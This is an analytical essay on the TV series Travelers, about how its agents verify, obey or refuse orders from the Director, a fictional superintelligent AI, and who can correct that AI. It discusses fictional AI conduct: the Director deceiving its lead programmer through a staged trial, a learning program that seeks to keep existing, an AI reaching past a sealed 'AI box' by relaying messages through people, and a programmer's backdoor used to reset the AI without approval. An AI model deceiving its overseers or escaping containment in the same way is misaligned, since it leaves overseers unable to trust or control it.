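Agents can't always recognise a false order by how unlike the Director it sounds, as "Ave Machina" shows. At the end of the episode, according to TV Tropes, the team has to believe that the Director planted a bomb so that the people nearby would be about to die and could become hosts. The travelers find this odd, but they have the reinforcements they wanted and don't press the matter. The Faction had sent the new arrivals, which the team learns only in "Jenny". By then, Jenny has passed on the altered antiviral formula and, as Metawitches' *Travelers Season 2 Episode 5* (2017) points out, the Faction has been using the team for months.

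The Director's real orders can be just as strange. In "Jacob," MacLaren tracks down Traveler 001, who has been murdering travelers. As the two men prepare to fight, child messengers tell both of them to stop (MetaFilter). An agent who ignored every order that seemed to help the enemy would have ignored that one. Because MacLaren doesn't know the Director's aims, he can't tell whether such an order is part of a plan or sabotage.

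### How 001 deceived Simon

Much earlier, Traveler 001 exploited this habit of obedience in Simon, Traveler 004, one of the most knowledgeable people in the program. Simon had helped to develop mind transfer in the future, and the Director sent him to the past to set up the travelers' communications. Metawitches' *Travelers Season 2 Episode 11* (2018), a recap of "Simon", describes him buying parts on the black market faster than his supplier can find them. After his arrival, his host's brain developed schizophrenia, and he ended up in a psychiatric institution.

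There 001, in the body of Vincent Ingram, told Simon that the Director wanted a transfer machine built in the twenty-first century. According to SciFi TV Rewatch's podcast notes, *Episode 230 Travelers S02E11-12 Simon/001* (2018), 001 also promised that the machine would help Simon recover his mental health. Simon built it, and 001 tested it on patients and on Marcy's host.

Simon's illness made him easier to deceive, but a healthy agent in his place would have had little more information to judge by. Vincent really was a traveler and knew things only a traveler could know. Simon had no team to ask. Orders without a full explanation were also normal, and he had followed them since he arrived.

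Simon's case also weakens the argument that agents need reasons. He was given a reason, but it was a lie that appealed to what he most wanted. Reasons help only if an agent can check them independently. In "Simon", when MacLaren's team finds him and questions who he is, he tells them to "ask the Director". Simon built the travelers' communications and assumes that somebody can do this, though he evidently never managed it himself. Metawitches' *Travelers Season 3 Episode 1* (2018) describes 001 still promising him a surprise from the Director in "Ilsa".

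### What authenticates an order

The Director reaches its agents in at least eight ways. Most prove only that the sender has a certain technology or knows a certain number.

| Channel | Example | What authenticates it |
|---|---|---|
| Child messenger | A neighbour's daughter gives MacLaren the coordinates of the trial ("Traveler 0027") | The child's sudden change of behaviour, which shows that somebody in the future is speaking but not who |
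| Adult messenger | Ellis ("Grace"); the dying David, who delivers Protocol Omega ("David") | The same, often at the cost of the speaker's life |
| Text message | The order to Trevor ("Grace") | His traveler number |
| New arrivals | Traveler 5401 announces the Director's plans for some prisoners ("Traveler 0027") | Having come from the future, which is no proof of loyalty once the Faction can send people too |
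| Another team | Hall explains why they must protect Anna ("21C") | A separate messenger had sent MacLaren's team to the same place |
| Historians' update | Traveler A-26 addresses the historians ("Update") | Seats with their numbers on them, and information that later proves correct |
| Dying patients on screens | The Director talks to Grace after her trial ("Traveler 0027") | She can ask questions and judge the answers |
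| Ilsa, the artificial intelligence | The Director contacts people in the present ("Ilsa") | Secret knowledge |

Agents are best protected when a second channel confirms the first. MacLaren would put little trust in Hall's word alone, having once had him arrested, but MacLaren's team has its own instructions to go to the same place. Being able to talk with the Director also helps. When it speaks to Grace through a series of dying people, each saying a line, she can challenge its account of the trial, whereas ordinary agents usually get only a short command.

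The Director's silence is no more reliable than its messages, because an agent who hears nothing can't tell whether the Director has no objection or has lost sight of him. Ellis's field hides the barn from the Director, and the attackers in "21C" carry a device that creates an area it can't see into.

The travelers do know how to identify each other. Metawitches' *Travelers Season 2 Episode 4* (2017) describes how, in "11:27", Carly buys a bomb from a stranger in an alley and proves who she is with code words and a text conversation on her phone. Trevor uses the same words when he delivers a bomb to somebody else. In "Grace", nobody can check an order to shoot MacLaren this carefully.

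Code words from the Director would have helped Boyd and Carly, but the traitor 0029, who was one of the Director's programmers, could have given any list of codes to the Faction. Changing the codes often, or giving each agent a different one, would have limited the damage.

The Director can prove its identity when it has to. In "Ilsa" it wants the head of the FBI, who has no protocol telling him to obey, to call off an operation against MacLaren's team. It gives another agent, Joanne Yates, details of a highly classified mission that she could not otherwise have known. The FBI head is shocked and cancels the operation. Trevor's text, by contrast, contained only his number and an order.

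## What happens when agents doubt or refuse an order?

Agents can disobey an order even when they can't check it. MacLaren's team first does so in the third episode, and what may be the Director's response to that refusal comes two seasons later.

### Philip's invented mission

In "Aleksander", Philip feels guilty about all the people Protocol 3 forbids him to save. He goes to the funeral of his host's friend Stephen, whose parents blame Philip for the death. He sends them some of his winnings from betting on horses and gives the FBI anonymous tips to prevent other deaths. After the Director cancels a transfer, Philip tries to persuade the others to save the intended host, but they refuse.

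He then tells them that a messenger has ordered them to rescue Aleksander, a kidnapped Romanian boy. Philip knows from the historical record that the captors will kill Aleksander and, according to Metawitches' *Travelers Season 1 Episode 3* (2016), then three more children. Philip can't know what will happen if Aleksander lives, because in the history he memorised the boy died as a child.

At the farmhouse, MacLaren and Carly question the couple while Philip and Marcy dig up another child's body in the basement. The couple's supposed son tells MacLaren in Romanian that he is really Aleksander. The Director then uses the boy as a messenger to tell the team that they are off mission and must abort, which means abandoning him. MacLaren obeys immediately, shouting, "We're off mission. Stand down!", according to the Travelers Wiki. Philip draws his weapon and refuses to leave. According to MetaFilter,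 the captors wound Philip in the shootout that follows, and MacLaren kills them both.

The Director does nothing to Philip in the episode. MacLaren is furious with him, but relents a little when Marcy reveals Philip's heroin addiction. The Director had ordered the team to stop an unauthorised rescue, and obeying would have left Aleksander to die. The Game of Nerds' *Travelers S3E3 Review Protocol 3* (2019) overstates this when it says the Director had "demanded" the boy's death. The Director may have been enforcing Protocol 3 without any view of Aleksander in particular.

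Philip was right to disobey, given what he knew. He was shot as a result, but he saved four children because the captors could no longer kill anyone. The whole team shares the blame for what happened next, because MacLaren asked Aleksander to lie about who had been at the house and nobody stayed in touch with him afterward.

### The order to kill the same boy

By "Protocol 3", Aleksander's mother has died and he has passed through a series of bad foster homes. During the night, Philip receives an order to kill Aleksander by three o'clock that afternoon. Metawitches' *Travelers Season 3 Episode 3* gives the fullest account of what follows. Trevor finds Philip unconscious from a heroin overdose, and Marcy revives him. MacLaren takes over the mission because he thinks his team caused the problem.

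Philip believes the Director meant the order as a lesson for defying it. Marcy and Carly doubt this, and doubt that anyone can be sure what Aleksander will become when history keeps changing. Philip answers by telling them about the historians' updates, where he has seen the terrible things the boy will do. Telling them also breaks Protocol 2H, and again nothing happens to him.

MacLaren and Trevor find the boy, Aleksander, hiding in a shed full of animal skins. They take him to a diner, where the owner has banned him for stealing peanut butter. MacLaren says the boy was only hungry and ends up punching the man. Afterwards MacLaren and Aleksander go into the woods, where the boy shows him his traps and cooks him a rabbit. They bury a coyote that MacLaren had to shoot because a trap had injured it. At three o'clock, as Aleksander kneels beside the grave, MacLaren points a gun at him. The boy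 stands up and says, "Traveler 3468, mission abort."

MacLaren never refused this order. He is certain he would have fired and can't bear to know it, so he has the team erase his memory of the day. The attempt fails because he is a detective. He wakes up suspicious and retraces his route from his car's location data.

The team assumes that the day with MacLaren changed Aleksander's future, since nobody had ever stood up for him like that. The Director doesn't explain. If the team is right, it is hard to see how the Director knew, because if MacLaren had fired, Aleksander would have had no later life for it to read about. It must have either predicted that life or seen a version of history in which the boy survived. A reader commenting on The Game of Nerds noticed Philip staring at the grave and then hurrying to take a yellow pill, and concluded that Philip remembers MacLaren killing the boy.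 That would mean the Director let it happen once before changing its mind.

Some viewers think the Director never wanted Aleksander dead. One of Metawitches' readers asks why the Director would wait until three o'clock unless it was testing whether a second rescue could work, and compares the episode to the biblical story of Abraham and Isaac. Metawitches thinks the lesson was probably for MacLaren. The deadline is weak evidence for either view, because the Director sets exact times for many of its missions. If it was a test, it was cruel, because it nearly killed Philip.

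Aleksander goes to new foster parents, and the mother speaks Romanian. Philip asks why the team didn't get a mission to change the boy's path in the first place. "Maybe we did," says Trevor, who thinks the Director is balancing more possibilities than any human could understand. Philip hates this answer. Trevor tells him he can't argue with the results, but Trevor's reasoning would have excused the killing just as easily.

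The episode reflects poorly on both Philip and the Director. Philip had rescued the boy, but no one looked after him, and he became a dangerous youth. The Director's solution was to have him killed, which turned out to be unnecessary, seemingly because of MacLaren's kindness, which nobody had ordered.

### MacLaren gives up his own protection

In "Bishop", MacLaren has to accept a mission before he knows what it is. He finds a sealed black case in his car with a note to keep it with him at all times, and Philip can't see inside it with any of his equipment. A traveler in the body of a Cabinet secretary's wife pushes the secretary to his death, then tells MacLaren to board a flight and sit next to Congressman Bishop. She says the case will open during the flight and he will then learn what it is for.

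It opens when the plane is already in trouble, and it contains a device that can protect two people, MacLaren and Bishop, from the crash. According to the Travelers Wiki, all 141 people on board died in the original history. Philip has memorised the crash, but he recognises the flight only when Carly looks up its number, after the plane has taken off.

Kat is also on board, having followed MacLaren because she thinks he is going to meet a lover. He gives her his place in the protective field and climbs into the tail, which Philip knows survived the original crash. The Director tells him through a flight attendant to stay on mission, but he ignores it.

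Kat and Bishop survive, and a traveler takes over Bishop's body as planned. Traveler medics reach MacLaren before his own team does. In the next episode, "Kathryn", they repair his injuries with nanites, microscopic medical machines, and Trevor undergoes a painful procedure to grow him a new heart. Metawitches' *Travelers Season 1 Episode 9* (2017) concludes that the Director doesn't really mind improvisation, since it sent only one message "for form's sake" and had medics ready nearby. The medics may have been there for someone else, because the new Bishop says he had expected a medical team to meet him. Either way, the Director used scarce medical help on an agent who had just disobeyed it.

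MacLaren refused only to let his wife die. He accepted the deaths of everyone else on the plane, which he could do little to prevent because the case had opened too late. His choice worked because the mission needed only Bishop to survive, but he would have died as a result without the Director's medics.

The Director's own plan for the flight turned out worse. The new Bishop was supposed to rise to higher office, but his host had a heart condition, undiagnosed before the crash. According to the Travelers Wiki, he was very likely to die before he could finish any long-term mission.

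### The bomb that Philip disarms

In "11:27" the team gets two missions for the same minute. Carly has to shoot Bishop to make him a martyr while he speaks against a bill that would let agricultural companies skip safety tests. Trevor and Philip must help Abby, an environmental activist, blow up a laboratory that has developed an invasive seed. The explosion will also cover the sound of Carly's shot. Bishop complains that his life has been wasted and wishes he had never volunteered, but he agrees to die.

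Abby loses her nerve at the security check and comes back to the van. She is explaining that meeting Trevor and Philip has changed her mind when a voice speaks through her and orders Trevor to take her place. The message kills her. Trevor knows there isn't time to plant the bomb and escape, but he takes it into the building. He sets it up and waits, but it doesn't go off, because Philip has disarmed it remotely.

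Outside, Bishop begins to have a heart attack. According to MetaFilter, MacLaren considers letting him die of it, then tells Carly to shoot. She has to escape without the bomb as a distraction, and Boyd happens to be there with a police car.

According to Metawitches, Philip defends himself afterwards by arguing that Bishop's death won't inspire a movement and that a rival company is only weeks behind with a similar seed. He adds that he could wipe the laboratory's files, or the team could bomb it later without losing anyone. MacLaren answers that they will do those things if the Director orders them. Carly is angry that Philip put her in danger, so he reminds her that she ignored an order to kill MacLaren. Later, Carly and Marcy see the laboratory explode in the distance and conclude that someone else has completed the mission. If their own team had carried it out, Trevor would have died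 and the laboratory would have been destroyed only a little sooner.

Everyone in the episode believes the orders came from the Director, and Microsoft's synopsis also attributes them to it. In the next episode, "Jenny", the team learns that the Director did not send the orders. It has been offline since Grace's reset, while the Faction could still send messengers. In the dialogue recorded by Metawitches, Carly and Philip together say that every mission since then was for the Faction. SpoilerTV's *Travelers - Jenny/U235* (2017), a review of the two episodes, interprets the scene the same way, and the Travelers Wiki states that the Faction ordered Bishop's assassination.

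So the Director probably never decided to turn Bishop into a martyr. The child messengers who stop MacLaren from fighting Traveler 001 in "Jacob" belong to the same period, and Metawitches also attributes them to the Faction, which still needed Philip alive. The mission against the seed is harder to explain, because the Faction also wants humanity to survive and had good reason to stop a plant that could ruin farmland. Metawitches suggests the Faction also used Trevor and Philip to learn about the seed's genetics, which then went into the virus.

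Events vindicate this refusal more clearly than any other in the series, though Philip never suspected that the order was false. He thought it was a bad plan and not worth his friend's life. Carly and MacLaren followed Protocol 1 and killed one of the Director's own agents for its enemies.

### Trevor's agreement with the Director

In the third-season episode "Trevor", the agent's friends are the ones who disobey. Trevor has temporal aphasia, a brain disorder that leaves him frozen for periods of time. The Director confirms that it is incurable and, according to Metawitches' *Travelers Season 3 Episode 7* (2018), that it was probably caused by the removal of an AI program from his brain. The program had jumped into him from the young messenger in "Naomi", and the Director had removed it.

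Trevor chooses to die without an order from the Director. According to MetaFilter, he volunteers to be overwritten so that another traveler can use his host's body, and the Director gives him 36 hours to settle his affairs. He invites Grace to dinner to say goodbye. He tells her that he and his wife were the first people whose minds were successfully transferred, and that they raised children in three separate lifetimes. His wife was the first victim of the disease. He had drawn up plans for a cure but never managed to build it.

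Grace and the team build it from what Trevor remembers, although he is reluctant. They treat him during one of his frozen periods, with the lights and cameras off so that the Director can't overwrite him. He wakes up angry that they have ignored his wishes and his agreement. When they turn the power back on, nothing happens.

The Director was wrong, or at least too pessimistic, to call the disease incurable. The only treatment was an unfinished idea in Trevor's memory, so perhaps the Director had no record of one that worked. Its restraint is easy to understand once he recovers, because it has nothing to gain by replacing one of its most experienced engineers. Trevor's friends were right about the medicine, but they overruled him by waiting until he couldn't object, while the Director had at least let him choose.

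### Hall obeys without believing

Rick Hall has been in the twenty-first century longer than MacLaren and has a much lower opinion of the program. In "Hall", the shootout between Hall's team and the Russian travelers shocks MacLaren, who asks why travelers would betray the mission. Hall's team tells him he must be new. According to Metawitches' *Travelers Season 1 Episode 4* (2016), he also learns that some travelers abandon the mission and go off on their own.

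Hall hasn't given up. He wants to take over MacLaren's team and tells MacLaren to kill his FBI partner, Walt Forbes, to prevent their exposure. MacLaren instead arrests Hall and his teammate Luca and delivers the device himself. Hall and Luca call themselves "the Director's orphans", according to Metawitches, but Hall goes back to work after prison. He gives Kat the drug that saves her life in "Update" and guards the future president in "21C". Metawitches argues that the Director only pretended to abandon him so that its enemies would leave him alone. The series never confirms this, and Hall shows no sign of knowing it.

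The same disillusionment leads Luca to join the Faction instead. In "Donner" he approaches the bomber in prison and hints that he has lost faith in the Director. By "Philip", he and Kyle, the historian on Hall's team, are both in the Faction, and they shoot Hall. As Hall is dying, he lets MacLaren's team search his memories to find out where the Faction is holding the kidnapped historians. The team rescues all the historians and tells Hall before he dies.

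The Director evidently doesn't need its agents to believe in it, but obedience like Hall's does little to protect it. He follows orders out of habit or professional pride, so he could follow a false order just as readily. Luca's defection also shows how much the Director risks by letting its agents feel abandoned.

### Which refusals the Director punishes

The Director seems to care less about which protocol an agent has broken than about whether the agent will still serve the plan, though it never states this as a policy. It overwrites the traveler in "Donner" who tries to expose the program and the programmer in "Traveler 0027" who secretly works for the Faction. It also tries to overwrite Traveler 001, who deserted and murdered other agents. All three had become threats to the program. But Philip goes back to work after saving Aleksander, as do MacLaren after the plane crash and the friends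 who hid Trevor. Hall's team says that some travelers walked away. They may be an exception, but the series doesn't show what happened to them.

The Director may also be less tolerant than it looks. It was offline when Philip disarmed the bomb, so it couldn't have punished him. It also didn't punish Boyd and Carly for refusing to kill MacLaren in "Grace", but Metawitches sees Jenny's confession as support for the guess that the Faction sent those orders too, though Jenny doesn't mention them. If the guess is right, some of the boldest acts of disobedience in the series weren't against the Director.

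An agent can't predict how the Director will react to a refusal without knowing who sent the order and what depends on it. Even the Director may not know until later history has changed. After Philip saved Aleksander, he heard nothing for two seasons, and then he was ordered to kill Aleksander. Philip took the order as punishment, but his friends disagreed, and none of them could find out who was right.

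In "David", Carly and Trevor race to disarm a nuclear bomb at the travelers' last archive without orders to do so. Carly wonders why the Director hasn't made it a mission. According to Metawitches' *Travelers Season 3 Episode 9* (2019), Trevor suggests she is driving too fast for a messenger to stop them. By the end of the episode the Director has invoked Protocol Omega, so it may already have given up on their world.

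## Who can inspect or correct the Director?

Refusing an order can stop a mission, but it doesn't change how the Director plans the next one. Only the programmers can change the Director. Grace, one of the programmers, does so near the end of the first season, and the Director has her tried for it in the second.

### The people who built it

In "Grace", MacLaren is appalled to learn that Grace has reset the Director, an AI that has run his generation's lives since long before he was born. "Before you were born, maybe," she answers. "But not me." As the Director's lead programmer, she thinks of it as software she knows how to repair.

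Metawitches argues that nobody but Grace treats the Director as an equal partner, though two of her friends come close. Trevor has also talked with the Director and thinks of it as a machine, and in the episode "Ilsa" Philip tells a new arrival, "It makes mistakes, just like us." But neither of them can check its code for those mistakes. In the episode "Trevor," Grace says she knows exactly what the Director can and can't do. She says the team gets away with breaking so many protocols because the Director is in awe of how often they succeed against the odds. Nobody else who worked on the Director explains its leniency. But Grace says this while trying to persuade a dying friend to accept treatment, so she may be flattering him.

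Four other programmers appear in the series: Ellis, who is Traveler 0014, and Travelers 009, 0017 and 0029. They are rivals as well as colleagues. Ellis calls Grace the Director's favourite, and she replies, "When you're not around."

### How Grace reset the Director

In the episode "Marcy", Ellis arrives in the body of a farmer. He has written a backdoor, a hidden way into the Director's software, and the Faction wants to use it to topple the Director. According to Metawitches' *Travelers Season 1 Episode 11* (2017), he has come to the past to hide the code where nobody can use it. Grace arrives the same day and tells him that she can use it.

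Grace has come without permission, and her four-hour halt to transfers cancelled dozens of missions, according to Metawitches. The halt ended when her intended host, the school counsellor, escaped from Trevor in the woods and called 911. As MetaFilter explains, the phone's location and the counsellor's voice put the counsellor back on record, and Grace took her body. The recorded time of death had already passed, so Grace killed a woman who was no longer about to die. Metawitches thinks Grace insisted on this host to be near Trevor. Being the counsellor also brought her close to Marcy, whom she needed for the reset.

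At the farm, Grace tells Ellis that she needs his code to save somebody's life and will destroy it afterwards. She does mean to save Marcy, but she doesn't mention resetting the Director. Grace shows Marcy the code on a computer screen while they chat about the physics of mind transfer, and Marcy can't look away. Grace calls it a calibration test. Over dinner, she explains that she will repackage Marcy's mind to bypass the damaged parts of the host's brain, but that Marcy will lose her memories of the twenty-first century. Marcy asks to talk to David first, but the transfer begins without her agreement while she is still waiting for him.

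A transfer creates a link between the future and the brain in the past. In the episode "Grace", Grace says the code Marcy had seen travelled through this link to the future as visual information. It restarted the Director's operating system, which Grace compares to pressing Control, Alt and Delete. She wanted to protect the Director from corruption by the Faction, but nobody else had approved the plan. Marcy didn't know she was carrying the code, and Metawitches notes that Ellis, who wrote it, heard about the reset only afterwards.

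Grace expected a brief power struggle, after which the Director would come back more secure than ever, but she was too optimistic. She says the reset put it offline only briefly, and the message that kills Ellis suggests it was working again by the end of the episode. But by "Jenny" it has been offline for a while, and in "U235", according to MetaFilter, Marcy says its reactor has already shut down. It needed uranium from the team before it could run again. A loss of power is a different problem from a restart, and it isn't clear how far the Director had recovered from the reset before it lost power.

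### The trial in "Traveler 0027"

Two episodes later, the Director orders a formal hearing in a church. Three programmers from the future take over the bodies of captured Faction members and sit as the tribunal. Traveler 009 presides as the Speaker, with 0017 and 0029 beside her. Grace asks who is maintaining the Director while they are all in the past, and they reply only that, unlike her, they came as instructed. Travelers can't go home, so the Director has apparently given up three programmers to put a fourth on trial. A viewer on MetaFilter wondered whether a transfer only copies the mind, which would leave the originals able to keep working.

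Grace faces two charges. The first is that she conspired against the Director, and the second is that she interrupted the Grand Plan, which the court counts as a high crime. She has little defence against the second charge, because she did halt the transfers. Trevor tries to take the blame for hiding her host, but the judges keep returning to her. The conspiracy charge depends on why she reset the Director. MacLaren testifies that she used Marcy's treatment to trick his team into helping. Grace keeps interrupting, and at one point admits that she wrote Protocol 2. When the Speaker tells her that the Director itself ordered the hearing, she is visibly upset and protests, "It knows what really happened."

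While questioning Marcy, 0029 claims to have studied her brain scans and says Grace must have removed more than a few months of memories, perhaps including her empathy. Grace insists she took out only redundant material. Marcy says the choice to die would have been hers and accuses Grace of using her. "Yes, I did," says Grace, who adds that she prevented a suicide. Metawitches distrusts 0029's claim about the scans because he turns out to be the traitor and Grace was using a new technique. But Marcy has a good case against Grace even without the scans, since Grace used her to carry a program and never told her.

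In her final statement, Grace tells the judges that they should be thanking her. She argues that without the reset, the Faction would have won and billions of people would have died of plague. She can't prove this, and the Faction released its plague while the Director was offline. The next morning the judges ask who corrupted the Director. Grace says that only a top programmer could have done it and agrees that she is the best of them, but points out that she was the one warning about it. The judges unanimously find her guilty.

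Grace waits for her sentence in a glass booth with three panels. Dying elderly patients in hospital beds appear on the panels, and the Director speaks to her through them, one line each. She tells it that she didn't betray it. It answers that she is "one of four candidates", that the probability of her guilt is negligible, and that it has not yet determined which of them is the traitor. The other three candidates are presumably her judges.

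Outside, 0029 apologises to Marcy for what Grace did and offers to recover her lost memories. He takes her to his base, where the quantum frame is, and finds his team dead. Marcy tells him to stop pretending, because she knows he wants Ellis's code from her brain. MacLaren's team rushes in. The Director tells Grace that it has confirmed 0029 as the traitor, thanks her for saving its life and says it will miss her. It then overwrites 0029. Nobody in the episode knows who killed his team, though viewers on MetaFilter guessed it was Traveler 001.

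### Why the Director deceived Grace

The Director had a practical reason for the deception. 0029 was more likely to go after the code if he believed that Grace had taken the blame, and her distress made the trial convincing. The Director also couldn't rule her out completely, since the probability of her guilt was negligible but not zero. The Director may have trusted MacLaren with more of the plan. He refuses to help Grace after the verdict, gives Trevor a meaningful nod, and arrives at 0029's base at the right moment. The episode doesn't show when he joined the operation, or whether Marcy had agreed to act as bait, as Metawitches assumes.

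Grace reasons that the Director knows she is innocent and so has no reason to try her. She is almost right about what it believes, but it tries her anyway. Her knowledge of its algorithms doesn't help her guess what it is doing. Afterwards it says it had hoped she would understand that the process was necessary. It agrees that she has suffered enough, but thanks her only in private.

In an essay on Grace's role, Metawitches suggests that the Director wanted its enemies to think she was unimportant so that they would leave her alone. This would explain the private thanks. The essay also supposes that the Director could have stopped her from halting the transfers but chose not to. If so, the Director put her on trial for something it had allowed. Nothing in the hearing supports this idea, and one could easily defend any decision by assuming that the Director secretly intended the result.

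The hearing gave the programmers no real power over the Director. The Director selected the judges, although it suspected them too, and disregarded their verdict when they convicted an innocent woman of conspiracy. The guilty man was one of the judges, and his vote helped convict her. The Director was right to overrule them, but nobody else had examined its reasons for thinking her innocent.

### Why a repair can look like an attack

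Grace and 0029 both had the expertise to change the Director, and Ellis's backdoor would have worked for either of them. Grace used it to repair the Director, but the Faction wanted it for an attack. Grace had promised to destroy the code, but 0029 still expected to find it in Marcy's brain. According to Metawitches, 001 asks Grace how to get the code out of Marcy at the very end of the third season.

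Even Grace's allies found it hard to tell the reset from sabotage. In the episode "Grace", Trevor reminds her that she came to the past illegally, took a host that wasn't meant for her and uploaded a virus. She says it was all for the greater good. "According to who, you?" he asks. He is right that she relied only on her own judgement.

The Director's thanks support her version, but they aren't independent evidence, because somebody who can change the Director's software might also be able to change what it says about her. 0029's work with the Faction is stronger evidence, because it confirms that there was a traitor among the programmers.

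Requiring a second programmer to approve every change would have made 0029's work harder. It could also have stopped Grace, because she would have had to reveal her plan to a colleague who might have been the traitor.

### The program in "Naomi"

The Director can also lose control of software it has made. In "Naomi", hackers attack a nuclear power plant, and the traveler team meant to stop them fails. The Director instead uses Naomi, a twelve-year-old on a school trip, who walks into the control room and stops the attack from a laptop. According to Metawitches' *Travelers Season 3 Episode 5*, Philip says the original explosion killed 9,000 people in the short term and ten times as many in the long term.

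A messenger program normally ends with a script that erases it from the child's brain. This one had to learn as it went so it could fight the hackers in real time. Trevor and Grace think the fight lasted so long that the program outgrew the Director's control. Grace says the Director took a risk based on probabilities and "mistakenly created an outlier".

Naomi's mother, who is secretly a traveler, asks for a programmer after her own team fails to help. Grace shows Naomi the standard shut-off script on a tablet. It seems to work, but by evening Naomi is reciting code again. Grace then tries a kill switch, which makes Naomi violently distressed. By now Grace believes the program is an emerging consciousness, and Marcy expects it to replace Naomi's mind within hours. The team injects Naomi with nanites, which Grace has to control by hand, but Grace can only hold the program back.

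Then 009, the Speaker from the trial, arrives and sets the nanites to destroy one another. Naomi wakes and bites Trevor, and Marcy has to shock the girl's heart back into rhythm. Naomi recovers, but the program has jumped into Trevor. Metawitches suspects 009 may be another traitor because she created the conditions for the program's escape. The episode doesn't confirm this, but the suspicion is understandable after 0029.

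The team takes Trevor to Ilsa's laboratory, where the Director speaks to the program directly. The program wants to continue existing. The Director says it never intended this but, as "recompense for my error", offers the program a place within itself to grow and learn for as long as the Director exists. The program accepts, and the Director separates it from Trevor's mind. In the episode "Trevor", he says the Director also spent half of a conversation apologising to him for the brain disorder that followed.

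The Director admits its mistake and saves Trevor when the programmers can't. But the program is now part of the Director, and nobody has checked how that will affect either of them. One viewer on MetaFilter saw the episode as evidence that the Director wants to spread itself across different platforms. The conversation doesn't show this, because the Director is taking a stray program back in. When Grace asks whether the procedure worked, the Director doesn't answer. Trevor later wakes up with a message for her from the Director, a hug.

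### Ilsa and the sealed laboratory

Dr Ivon Teslia, a present-day scientist, built the AI Ilsa to use quantum principles instead of ordinary computer logic. According to Metawitches, he tells FBI agent Joanne Yates that perhaps three other AIs in the world are as powerful, and that Ilsa is practically a newborn. He keeps it in an "AI box", a laboratory with no connection to the outside world, because he thinks an emerging superintelligence should encounter new information carefully.

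His precautions don't keep the Director out. In the episode "Ilsa", it speaks to Yates through Teslia's machine, also called Ilsa, and describes itself as "a sentient multi-zettaflop quantum frame", meaning a conscious, extremely fast quantum computer. One viewer on MetaFilter thought the Director got in because Grace had connected Ilsa to the internet. Another pointed out that it had contacted Yates before Grace was involved. The first viewer then suggested that Ilsa has a T.E.L.L., like any other recipient of a message.

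The Director says that it can't communicate outside the laboratory by itself, so it has people pass on its messages. Teslia contacts Yates on its behalf and later sends her a text that correctly predicts a plane's crash landing. Yates then warns the FBI that its planned assault on the travelers will lead to the end of civilisation. According to MetaFilter, the head of the FBI gives way only when she reminds him of a bargain he once made. Teslia's box, which could block a signal, couldn't stop him from passing on a message. Yates has good evidence that the Director knows the future, but she can't check whether the assault would have been so disastrous.

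Ilsa also gives Grace a way to argue with the Director. In the episode "Trevor", she and the team time Trevor's frozen periods, and she asks Ilsa to find a pattern that will predict them. MacLaren warns her that the Director will find out, and she says she is counting on it. Ilsa projects the results of 70,000 variations, all failures. The Director breaks in and says that continuing will only produce more failures. It explains that the second law of thermodynamics, under which disorder in a closed system never decreases, makes a permanent solution impossible. Grace and MacLaren reply that no human life is permanent and they only want more time.

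They have found a flaw in its reasoning, because Trevor doesn't need a permanent cure to benefit from treatment. The Director doesn't concede the point, but says it has to respect his decision and that he expressed doubts about the treatment six minutes ago. Grace objects that it shouldn't be able to consider a plan that takes a life, and it answers that the plan was Trevor's idea. Her objection is odd, since the Director regularly executes travelers by overwriting them. She may mean a narrower restriction, or the Director may have changed since she last worked on it. She could perhaps have found out if she had access to its code, but in the laboratory she can only argue. When that fails, she takes the data she needs from Ilsa, goes back to the team and tells them to turn off the power.

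## What does the Faction object to, and does its case hold?

The Faction wants people to make the decisions instead of the Director, and is willing to shut the Director down. Grace, by contrast, argues with the Director but wants it to keep working. The Faction's members come from a later version of the travelers' future, which the travelers' missions helped produce.

### Where the Faction came from

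The Faction began in Shelter 41, which collapsed in the team's history but survived in Ellis's. According to the team's recollections in Metawitches' *travelers season 1 episode 12 grace recap* (2017), the shelter collapsed when Philip was a child, at six in the morning as the wake-up bell rang. MacLaren blames a structural flaw and the weight of the ice above it.

The episodes don't show which mission saved the shelter. Donahue (2018), in *Finished Travelers Season 2… What Now?*, credits the asteroid's deflection, the travelers' biggest achievement. The Travelers Wiki rejects this because the Faction kidnaps four of the team in "Room 101", one episode before the deflection, so the people behind the kidnapping must have lived in a future where the asteroid still hit. Metawitches reaches the same conclusion, and Bloom also warns of a less united future before anyone fires the laser.

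The wiki then places the decisive change somewhere in the first four episodes. This claim is more doubtful because it assumes that MacLaren's team caused the change, but any of the thousands of travelers working around the world could have done it.

Whoever saved Shelter 41, its people have reason to fear the old history, because they are dead in it. In "U235", according to Metawitches' *Travelers Season 2 Episode 6*, Philip talks to a Faction traveler in the body of Walt Forbes, MacLaren's FBI partner, and recalls the days when the shelter lay in ruins as the good old days. The traveler replies that he doesn't think that future was ever real.

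### The prisoners and the mass arrivals

In "Room 101" the captors ask their prisoners when they are from, what their mission is, what the Grand Plan is and how the world ends. People from the future should already know some of this. Grace later explains that the Faction was testing the team's loyalty and stopping a mission it disagreed with. It succeeded in the second aim, since MacLaren had to cancel a joint mission with the family team. According to the Travelers Wiki, the Faction probably hired the kidnapper locally, which might also explain the basic questions.

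The Faction came to the past in large numbers after Grace's reset. Jenny, the traveler who had been helping Philip with his addiction, describes this in the episode named after her. The two sides in the future had been fighting over the Director, and control passed back and forth. When the Faction lost access to the past because of the reset, it decided to shut down the reactor. In its last moment of control, it sent everyone it could at once into the quantum frame, which Grace says can hold thousands of minds.

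After that the Faction could send only messengers, because transferring a mind requires the Director's processing power, which the rebels had needed for their own escape from the Director.

The stored minds also need bodies, and the Faction doesn't limit itself to people who are about to die. In "Traveler 0027" it hides the frame at a rave and overwrites almost everyone there. According to Metawitches, David's girlfriend, Blair, escapes because she is in the ladies' room. MacLaren's team eventually secures the frame, but many of the Faction's people have already left it.

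### The altered virus

In the original history, a flu outbreak killed 70,000 people worldwide. In "Jenny", the team receives doses of an antiviral drug and orders to secretly inject three people who would otherwise die: a flight attendant, a personal trainer and a travel blogger. Other travelers do the same in other countries. But the drug makes the flu far more dangerous, and the three patients have jobs that will help spread it.

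The Faction divided the work so that its helpers didn't understand what they were doing. It needed Philip, a historian, because the formula was long and its own people couldn't record messengers, whose signals caused static on their devices. A messenger recited the formula to Philip. Jenny then drugged him and had him write it out, and he woke up with no memory of doing so. Derek, a traveler doctor, made the drug from the formula. He thought the Director had asked him for an antiviral, but the formula was designed to speed up genetic changes in the existing virus.

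Two weeks after the first injections, Marcy estimates that more than four million people are infected and that the number will reach ten million the next day. This conflicts with Metawitches' report that each patient infects two others and that the incubation period is ten days, since ten teams couldn't cause millions of cases in two weeks at that rate. The intended death toll is clearer, and Metawitches and MetaFilter give the same numbers for it. Jenny says that the virus will preserve 70% of the population, and Philip replies that she is murdering over two billion people. That is more than 28,000 times as many as the original flu killed.

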